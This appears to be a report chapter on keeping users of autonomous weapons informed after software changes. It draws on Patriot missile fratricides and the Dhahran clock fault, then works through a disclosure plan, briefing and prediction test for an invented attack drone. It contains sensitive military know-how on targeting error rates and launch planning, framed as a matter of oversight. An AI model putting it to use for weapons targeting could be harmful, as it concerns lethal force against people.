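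The training also did not suit the traffic over Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have displayed about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time would not have guessed this.

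After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launcher fired. Hawley writes that they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because automatic mode was on, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit White's aircraft. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

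| Type of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, and Patriot's software used very broad criteria for recognising missiles | Radar interference created a false missile track |
| Procedure | The aircraft's return route took no account of Patriot positions, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence | Launchers were on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode |
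| Information | The crew had not learned about the known misclassification, and the airmen didn't know their IFF had failed | The officer didn't know or didn't remember that "ready" would mean "fire" |

A warning that descending aircraft could look like missiles might not have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the battery's crew a reason to hold fire. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information.

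The airmen had no warning either. They had procedures for flying without IFF but no reason to use them, because the cockpit did not show certain power failures. For the F/A-18, one sentence explaining what "ready" meant in automatic mode could have prevented that launch, although the officer might still have decided to fire at the false track.

### A warning that was too vague

A 1991 warning to Patriot crews about a different fault left out the fact they needed. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the computer made a small error when it converted its clock time. The error grew as the system ran, until the radar looked for incoming missiles in the wrong place.

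On 11 February, during the Gulf War, Israeli data showed that the radar's search window had shifted by 20 per cent after the system had run for eight hours. At a shift of 50 per cent, the system could no longer track a Scud, the ballistic missile Iraq was firing. The shift grew by 2.5 percentage points an hour, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, but Army officials didn't work this out. On 21 February, the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials had assumed that nobody would run the system long enough for it to fail.

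Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the software had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack.

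The crew could have managed without the software repair by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. They needed only this warning: "Restart the computer every four hours. After about 20 hours, it can't track Scuds." A fault notice should give the conditions that cause the fault, its effect and what to do until the repair arrives.

### Keeping briefings correct

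After a weapon enters service, a force can keep its briefings correct by repeating five steps:

1. Look for changes in the software, the surroundings, the targets, the enemy's tactics and the force's own orders.
2. Judge whether each change affects what the weapon does or the limits on its use.
3. List the people who must know before the next use.
4. Have them confirm the message in a way that shows they understood it.
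5. Suspend the weapon, or the affected mode, wherever the message can't get through.

Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense directive requires officials to check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data and the way people use it. The directive also requires tests to show that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a legal review, just as the original did. It also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

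The directive has much less on telling users. The services don't have to finish their periodic reviews of training and doctrine before anyone uses the changed weapon.

The size of a software change is a poor guide to whether it matters. Suppose engineers alter one number in the radar-hunting drone's software so that it detects weaker signals. They may consider this minor, but the drone can now pick up civilian transmitters from further away, and the five-kilometre limit may no longer be enough. Testers should therefore check whether a change makes any sentence in the existing briefings false. Size is a particularly poor guide for software that learns from data. Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to a dataset can alter such a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Until tests show otherwise, the force should assume that retraining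 has changed the drone's behaviour.

The people who must know depend on the change.

| Change | Example for the radar drone | Who must know before the next launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | It can detect weaker signals | Operators, tactical commanders, planners, legal advisers and maintainers |
| Surroundings | A port in the search area switches on a new harbour radar | Planners and the tactical commander |
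| Targets | The enemy starts using a radar that isn't in the signal library | Higher and tactical commanders, planners |
| Enemy tactics | The enemy places decoy transmitters beside hospitals | Everyone who plans, approves or supervises a launch |
| Orders | Operators must keep the drone on standby until a second officer agrees | Operators and every commander who can change its status |

The last row comes from the F/A-18 case, in which a new safety measure changed the effect of a familiar order. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends explaining any departure from a system's design philosophy to people who used the earlier version. Changes in what a command word does should also be explained to the crews who use it.

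A fault in one drone probably exists in every drone with the same software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas a whole fleet of autonomous weapons may fail in the same way at once. If one unit finds a fault, every unit with that version needs to know. Even a prompt notice may be too late for weapons already in the air. For example, a Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it.

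A signature shows only that a notice arrived, so a better check is to ask a question that someone who knows only the old version would get wrong, such as "How far from another transmitter must the target now be?" Units should also report which software version each drone has, because a notice can arrive before the update does. At Dhahran, the warning came days before the repair. A unit can also easily end up with only some of its drones updated, and its operators then need both sets of limits and a label on each drone showing its version.

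Suspending a weapon can also lead to deaths. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. If a radar drone's fault affects only its unsupervised mode, a unit that is out of contact could keep using the drone in semi-autonomous mode, but the force has to issue the rule for this in advance. For example, the rule could be that unsupervised launches stop whenever a unit has received no notices for seven days.

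### How reports from the field get lost

The force also needs a way for operators to report faults. An operator who sees the drone turn towards the wrong signal should report the time, place and software version and send any recorded data. Her commander then decides whether to stop using the drone, testers try to reproduce the fault, and legal reviewers check whether their conditions still hold.

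Some faults leave no record. In 1991, Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and GAO reports that American commanders refused portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and the data revealed the clock error. A one-way drone destroys its own memory when it attacks, so it has to send its data before impact, and if it is beyond radio range, investigators may have only the wreckage to examine.

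Crews may also work around a fault without reporting it. Before the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, operators regularly disabled its touch-screen controls to avoid accidental rudder changes. *Machine Failing* reports that the Navy surveyed crews about the navigation system only after the collision and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

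In other cases, the person who understands the fault is outside the chain of command. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, said operators saw missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). In his account, quoted by The Register (2004), a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" His warning helped that crew, but a unit without a technician nearby would have had no such warning.

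Even a written report can lose important information as it moves up the chain of command. Hawley found that officials often dismissed human errors in Patriot tests as isolated training problems to fix later, and that most were never fixed. A later software upgrade was supposed to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed, but its tests again produced simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The request to release the upgrade contained "the usual 'all is well with the system' comments" and mostly left out these results, so an official who read only the request would not have known what to ask.

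Blame can end an inquiry too early, because investigators who look only at the crew will find little to tell other crews about the equipment. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, although Hawley considered it unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. By contrast, investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Machine Failing* notes that the official report on the USS Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never the company that developed the ship's combat system.

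A force could give every fault report a number and a named engineer, and require that the unit get a reply even if the testers can't reproduce the fault. Someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule should decide when to close the case.

### Faster updates and outdated knowledge

The Pentagon wants to change its software faster, and its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages developers to use AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Defence organisations must also monitor how AI systems perform in operation and keep records of the AI models, versions and significant datasets used to write or test software. Those records would help an engineer trace a fault in the radar drone,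 but Harper describes no requirement to tell a weapon's users what has changed.

Wood and Hamilton see good reasons to update a weapon often, because its software may work better after retraining on recent data from the war. But testing one version can take longer than building the next. To address this, they want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. They don't think cutting rules will solve the problem.

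Such an adviser could help users as well as reviewers by noticing early that an update will change the drone's limits and drafting the notice before release. But the companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and Wood and Hamilton present the advisers as support that adds no oversight. A company in a hurry could make the most important change without consulting them. The force would still need its own tests and someone responsible for telling its units about changes.

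Wood and Hamilton write that forces in Ukraine have adapted software within days, though they don't give the number of updates for any particular drone. The evidence from Ukraine doesn't show how well users keep up with these changes. If a unit installs a new version every week and each explanation arrives ten days after the software, its operators' knowledge will always be one or two versions behind. The force could hold back each update until the explanation arrives, but the unit would then fight with older software, and perhaps with a fault that engineers have already corrected.

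Dhahran is a strong argument for delivering software fixes quickly. The Army released the corrected software on 16 February, nine days before the attack, and faster delivery could have saved 28 lives. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, developers patched the Air Force's planning software as the number of flights exceeded what it was designed to handle, and *Machine Failing* credits this approach with making the airlift safer. However, that software scheduled aircraft and did not choose targets.

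Horowitz and Scharre argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that operators need enough information to use a weapon lawfully. This is a reason to wait until operators have been told about a software change before they use the updated weapon. If the new version searches a wider area or behaves differently after losing its communications link, they need to know more than how last month's version behaved.

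A reasonable compromise is to sort updates by their effect. If a change only narrows what the weapon can attack, units can usually install it at once with a one-line notice. If it adds targets or extends the area, search time or permitted conditions, units should wait to install it until the users have confirmed that they understand it. Narrowing also carries some risk. The Ministry of Defence inquiry thought Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado, but a crew that hadn't heard about them could have relied on the system to detect a missile it no longer recognised. Non-urgent changes can go out together once a month, so crews have fewer versions to learn.

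## Writing and testing a disclosure plan: a worked example

A disclosure plan lists who learns what about a weapon, when, and in what form. To write one, staff have to settle questions that a general policy can leave open, such as which commander receives the test results and who estimates the civilian traffic. This example uses an invented armed drone, the Plover, and invented test results.

The force uses the Plover in two ways. At a base, it attacks incoming drones while an operator watches a screen and can stop each attack. In a vehicle search, it flies beyond radio range to an area marked on a map, looks for military vehicles for up to an hour and attacks the ones it finds. Nobody can watch it or call it back. Under the American directive, the first use would probably be exempt from senior review, but the second would not.

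### A table for each use

The first table covers the defence of the base.

| Role | Operating limits | Measured performance | Internal workings | Live status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Guarded zone, worst permitted weather | Mistakes she can still stop | What it does if the link fails | Objects it is tracking, the one it has chosen, seconds left to stop it |
| Tactical commander | Guarded zone, hours of use, friendly flight paths | How often it missed a drone or chose a friendly aircraft | What it does if the link fails | Whether it is on, and what it has attacked |
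| Planner | Same as the commander | Full test report | How it tells drones from other flying objects | None |
| Higher commander | Which bases may use it | Results from every base | None | None |
| Legal adviser | Conditions in the legal review | Errors involving civilian aircraft | How it tells drones from other flying objects | None |
| Maintainer | Permitted wear, approved software version | None | Technical manual | Self-test results |
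| Nearby troops | Where and when to keep their own drones grounded | None | None | A warning light while it is on |

The second covers the vehicle search.

| Role | Operating limits | Measured performance | Internal workings | Live status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Search area, time limit, worst permitted weather | Conditions in which it fails | What it does when the hour is up | Self-test and loaded map before launch, then nothing |
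| Tactical commander | Search area, time limit, most civilian traffic allowed | Share of military and of civilian vehicles it attacks, and what to expect in today's traffic | What it looks for in a vehicle | Nothing after launch |
| Planner | Same as the commander | Full test report | How it tells military vehicles from civilian ones | None |
| Higher commander | Which units may use it, and in what kind of area | Wrong attacks to expect over the whole campaign | None | None |
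| Legal adviser | Conditions in the legal review of this use | Errors involving civilian vehicles | How it tells military vehicles from civilian ones | None |
| Maintainer | Permitted wear, approved software version | None | Technical manual | Self-test results |
| Nearby troops | Area to stay out of, and until when | None | Which of their own vehicles it might attack | None |

At the base, the operator studies the drone's typical mistakes so she can recognise them on the screen. In the search, her last decision is whether to launch, so she needs to know which conditions make the drone fail. The drone loses its link on every search, so she learns what it does at the end of the hour instead. Before launch, she can still check that it has loaded the right map.

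All four cells change for the tactical commander. At the base she can set the zone and hours once, watch the results and switch the drone off after a bad attack. Each search, by contrast, is a separate decision she can't reverse. Her limits therefore include a ceiling on civilian traffic, and she needs error rates she can apply to a particular road. Knowing what the drone looks for helps her think of vehicles the testers never tried. Her briefing should state that she will receive no live status, because she may otherwise expect to be able to call the drone back.

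The planner and the legal adviser need to know how the drone sorts vehicles rather than airborne objects. The adviser also needs the conditions the legal review set for this use.

The higher commander must decide which units may search and where. In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) suggests giving divisions or joint task forces control of the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and giving brigades or even battalions control of others. The higher commander also needs the total number of wrong attacks across the campaign, which is 20 if 50 searches average 0.4 each.

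Troops near the base can see a warning light, but troops near a search area can't, so they need a boundary, an end time and a list of their own vehicles that the drone might attack. The maintainer needs the same information in both cases because the drone is the same.

In every cell that isn't empty, staff should add who supplies the information, in what form and by when. For example, an entry might read, "The brigade intelligence officer gives the planner a written range for civilian traffic two hours before launch."

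### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the Plover attacks 95 per cent of the military vehicles it encounters and 2 per cent of the civilian ones. The unit launches enough drones to attack every vehicle they classify as military, and the drones encounter each vehicle once.

| Vehicles in the area | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
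| 20 military, 20 civilian | 19 | 0.4 | 2% | 96.5% |
| 20 military, 200 civilian | 19 | 4 | 17% | 97.7% |
| 20 military, 2,000 civilian | 19 | 40 | 68% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all vehicles that the drones classify correctly, including civilian vehicles they leave alone. It rises with traffic because there are more civilian vehicles to ignore. A commander who knew only this figure might conclude that the busiest road was the best place to launch.

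The share of attacks that are correct depends on both error rates and on the mix of vehicles. For the second row it is (0.95 × 20) ÷ (0.95 × 20 + 0.02 × 200), or 19 ÷ 23, which is 83 per cent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate the chance that a person flagged by a surveillance system is a real target.

Ignoring the mix is called the base-rate fallacy, and specialists commit it too. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that designers of systems that detect intruders on computer networks still lack a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be, two decades after a well-known warning. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives an example in which software that checks structures for damage is 95 per cent accurate, but only about 2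 per cent of its alarms are right because damage is so rare.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, which is 95 per cent for the Plover. Precision is the share of the system's positive identifications that are right. The Plover's precision falls from 98 per cent in the first row to 32 per cent in the third, so a precision figure from a test range with equal numbers of tanks and cars doesn't apply to a real road.

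Training data can create the same problem. The MOD's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British rulebook on military AI, notes that developers may have to over-represent rare objects in their data so that a system learns to recognise them. It also advises that test data split off from a larger set should share the characteristics of the whole. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a precision figure calculated from such data could reflect far more tanks than any road has. The commander's briefing should give the 95 and 2 per cent rates separately, and the planner should work out the expected number of attacks for each search.

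Those expected numbers are averages. If the errors are independent, an average of 0.4 wrong attacks means a one-in-three chance of at least one. With 200 civilian vehicles, the chance is 98 per cent, and anywhere from one to eight wrong attacks would be unsurprising. Errors may also come in clusters. If the drone mistakes one model of lorry for a military vehicle and a haulage company sends ten of them in a convoy, it may attack all ten.

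### Who estimates the traffic

The traffic figure has to come from intelligence staff. JSP 936 requires monitoring of a system's operating environment but doesn't assign that job to a particular office. Deveraux proposes a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, the time a weapon may operate without human contact and the types of target, but has no item for civilian traffic. The disclosure plan should make the launching brigade's intelligence officer responsible for the estimate and have the planner combine it with the error rates.

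The intelligence officer has to count all the vehicles the drones will meet during the search. If a photograph shows 50 civilian vehicles and 50 new ones replace them every 15 minutes, the drones will meet 200 in an hour. If the drones pass each vehicle three times, with a separate 2 per cent risk of a wrong attack each time, the risk to each vehicle is nearly 6 per cent, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises from four to about 12.

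The planner can also work backwards from a limit. No treaty sets an acceptable number of wrong attacks, but suppose the commander decides that this operation could justify an expected total of at most one. At a 2 per cent error rate, she can launch only if the drones will meet 50 civilian vehicles or fewer.

Another option is to narrow the range of targets. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones, but warns that allowing only easily recognised targets would make the weapons less useful. Suppose eight of the 20 military vehicles run on tracks, and that attacking only tracked vehicles cuts the civilian error rate to 0.2 per cent. With 200 civilian vehicles present, the unit could expect 7.6 correct attacks and 0.4 wrong ones. It would destroy fewer than half as many targets but make a tenth as many mistakes.

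### Published templates

Staff can borrow from several existing forms. A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's intended use and its test results under various conditions. The Pentagon's test manual requires one in the test plan. *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), includes a table of who contributes to which fields of a data card. A disclosure plan needs a similar table, with another column for who reads each field.

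A model card covers only the software. A handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre, summarised in Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, adds system cards because model cards alone don't show enough of a system's risks and surroundings. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, has published a system card template for British national security. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), an outline from the American standards agency, also includes plans for templates, though it is meant more as a general guide than as a detailed account of every field.

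These cards suit planners and legal advisers, but because they describe a system over months or years, they can't include this morning's traffic. The US Army's safety release is closer to what a commander needs. According to *Safety Verification*, an archived page from the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), soldiers must have a release before they train with, use or maintain equipment that the Army hasn't fielded. The release lists the hazards, operating limits and precautions for one event, at a stated time and place, and expires when the event ends.

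ATEC asks ten questions before issuing a release, including who will use the equipment, in what weather and terrain, and how they will be trained. Its examples of hazards, such as noise and electric shock, are mostly dangers to soldiers, so staff would have to add the danger to civilians. The procedure may also have changed, because ATEC quotes a 2007 regulation and the Department of the Army's *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023) is a major revision of it.

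### A commander's briefing and an operator's card

This sample briefing is for a vehicle search and, like a safety release, covers a single event.

> **Plover vehicle search, Saturday, 05:00 to 06:00.** After launch, you cannot recall the drones or see what they attack. They will stay inside the area on the map for one hour and attack any vehicle they identify as military. They identify vehicles mainly by shape, so they may mistake some farm and building machines for military vehicles. In tests, they attacked 95 of every 100 military vehicles and 2 of every 100 civilian ones. Expect about 20 military vehicles and 20 to 50 civilian ones. On average, that means about 19 correct attacks and up to one wrong one. The chance of at least one wrong attack is between one in three and two in three. By 07:00, expect 200 civilian vehicles an hour and about four wrong attacks. If the launch is late, get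 a new briefing. Nobody has tested the drones in snow, thick dust or heavy smoke. The brigade intelligence officer based the traffic estimate on photographs from the last three Saturdays. Call her if anything on the road has changed, and call the duty engineer with questions about the drones.

The operator's card is for the base, where she has the most to do during an attack.

> **Plover base defence**
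>
> 1. Check that the Plover's software version matches the one on this card.
> 2. Ask the control tower which friendly aircraft are due.
> 3. Test the stop button.
> 4. Watch the object in the red box. You have about eight seconds to stop the attack.
> 5. Stop the attack if the object is on a friendly flight path. The Plover sometimes targets friendly drones returning to base.
> 6. If you can't tell what the object is, stop the attack unless the base alarm has sounded.
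> 7. If the screen shows "link lost", the Plover will break off the attack and land. Clear the landing area and tell the commander.

Line 6 is an order from the base commander. Stopping the drone could let a real attack through, and failing to stop it could destroy a friendly aircraft, so she should choose between those risks beforehand rather than leave the operator to do it in eight seconds. Line 7 would be dangerously wrong in a vehicle search, where the drone carries on after losing its link, so the cards for the two uses should be different colours.

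### Testing whether people know enough

A commander may be able to repeat the briefing but not apply it, so a better test is to describe situations the briefing doesn't mention and ask her what the drone will do. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was expected to handle, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also evaluate the instructions, but the manual doesn't set a pass mark for any of this.

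Questions for the commander of the vehicle search might include these:

| Situation | What the Plover does | What to revise if people get it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tracked excavator crosses the area | It may attack, because it judges mainly by shape | Internal workings |
| An enemy lorry drives out of the area | It stops following at the boundary | Operating limits |
| A ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch | It carries on until the hour is up | The warning that nobody can recall it |
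| A market brings 300 more cars onto the road | It attacks about six more civilian vehicles | Measured performance |
| Smoke from a burning oil tank covers the road | Nobody knows | The list of untested conditions |

Whoever writes the briefing shouldn't see the test questions beforehand, or the briefing may cover only what is tested. The manual has a similar precaution for software, where an independent set of test data is withheld from the developers.

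Researchers use prediction tests to study how well people understand AI. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants predicted how the software would classify eight examples, rated their confidence and explained their answers in writing. The explanations are useful because a correct prediction doesn't show that someone knows why the system behaves as it does, as *Micro-entries* (2020) points out. A commander may correctly predict that the Plover will ignore a white ambulance, but think this is because it recognises the red cross. If it actually ignores vans, she will wrongly expect it to ignore an ambulance built on an army lorry.

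A force could require eight correct answers out of ten. If every question had two possible answers, someone who guessed would pass about one time in 18. Adding "nobody knows" as a third answer cuts that to about one in 300 and reveals who is too sure of what the drone will do. Some questions should have to be answered correctly whatever the total score. For example, anyone who wrongly thinks she can recall the drones after a ceasefire shouldn't authorise a launch.

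If one officer fails the test, she probably needs more teaching and a new set of questions. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports an online experiment with 102 people in which anyone who answered a question about a simulated robot wrongly had to return to the robot's description until they got the answer right. Reusing questions is risky when the test is about a weapon, because people can pass by eliminating the wrong answers.

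If many officers miss the same question, the briefing is probably at fault. Suppose seven of 12 majors read "2 per cent of civilian vehicles" as "2 per cent of attacks" and expect the market to make no difference. The staff should rewrite the sentence using numbers of vehicles instead of a percentage and try it on 12 other majors, since the first group now knows the answer. They can also find out which sentences are unnecessary by giving half of a group a shorter version. If both halves do equally well on the test and make the same launch decisions, the shorter version may be enough.

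Deveraux wants certified operators to have a formal qualification, based on classroom work and graded simulated missions. A prediction test would fit easily into such a course, and the commanders who authorise launches should take the test too.

No test can cover a fault that nobody has found. In Jonathan Kwik's example in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, a reflection from a stained-glass window makes an otherwise reliable weapon malfunction. Known faults can also be hard to predict. In an experiment described in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), people became worse at predicting a model's failures as the model and its data grew more complicated. If officers keep failing after several rewrites, the force should tighten the weapon's operating limits instead of lengthening the briefing.

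### When the traffic estimate is wrong

A commander who fully understands the drone can still receive a bad traffic estimate. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British case study produced with Dstl, describes a similar, hypothetical failure. A commander under time pressure orders a strike because it was recommended by an AI system that relied on flawed data about civilian movements. The strike causes excessive casualties and doesn't achieve its objective.

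The case study suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of its civilian data or required further checks. It proposes that such systems show uncertainties, explain their recommendations and offer alternatives. It holds developers responsible for the system's accuracy and the military for training, while commanders remain "ultimately accountable". But it doesn't name anyone who should have checked the data on civilians.

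The Plover's commander faces the same danger, but its source is an intelligence officer's traffic estimate. No display will show her after launch that the estimate was wrong, so the warning has to be in the briefing. The standard she would have to meet if she missed it is less clear. Published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set one for a commander who orders a strike on an AI system's recommendation, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

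Staff can test for this problem by planting an error. They could give commanders a briefing for a Saturday launch with a traffic estimate based on photographs from a Tuesday, when there is no market. If most commanders authorise the launch without asking about the date of the photographs, the staff could move that date next to the number of vehicles, or have the intelligence officer confirm the estimate to the commander in person before each launch.
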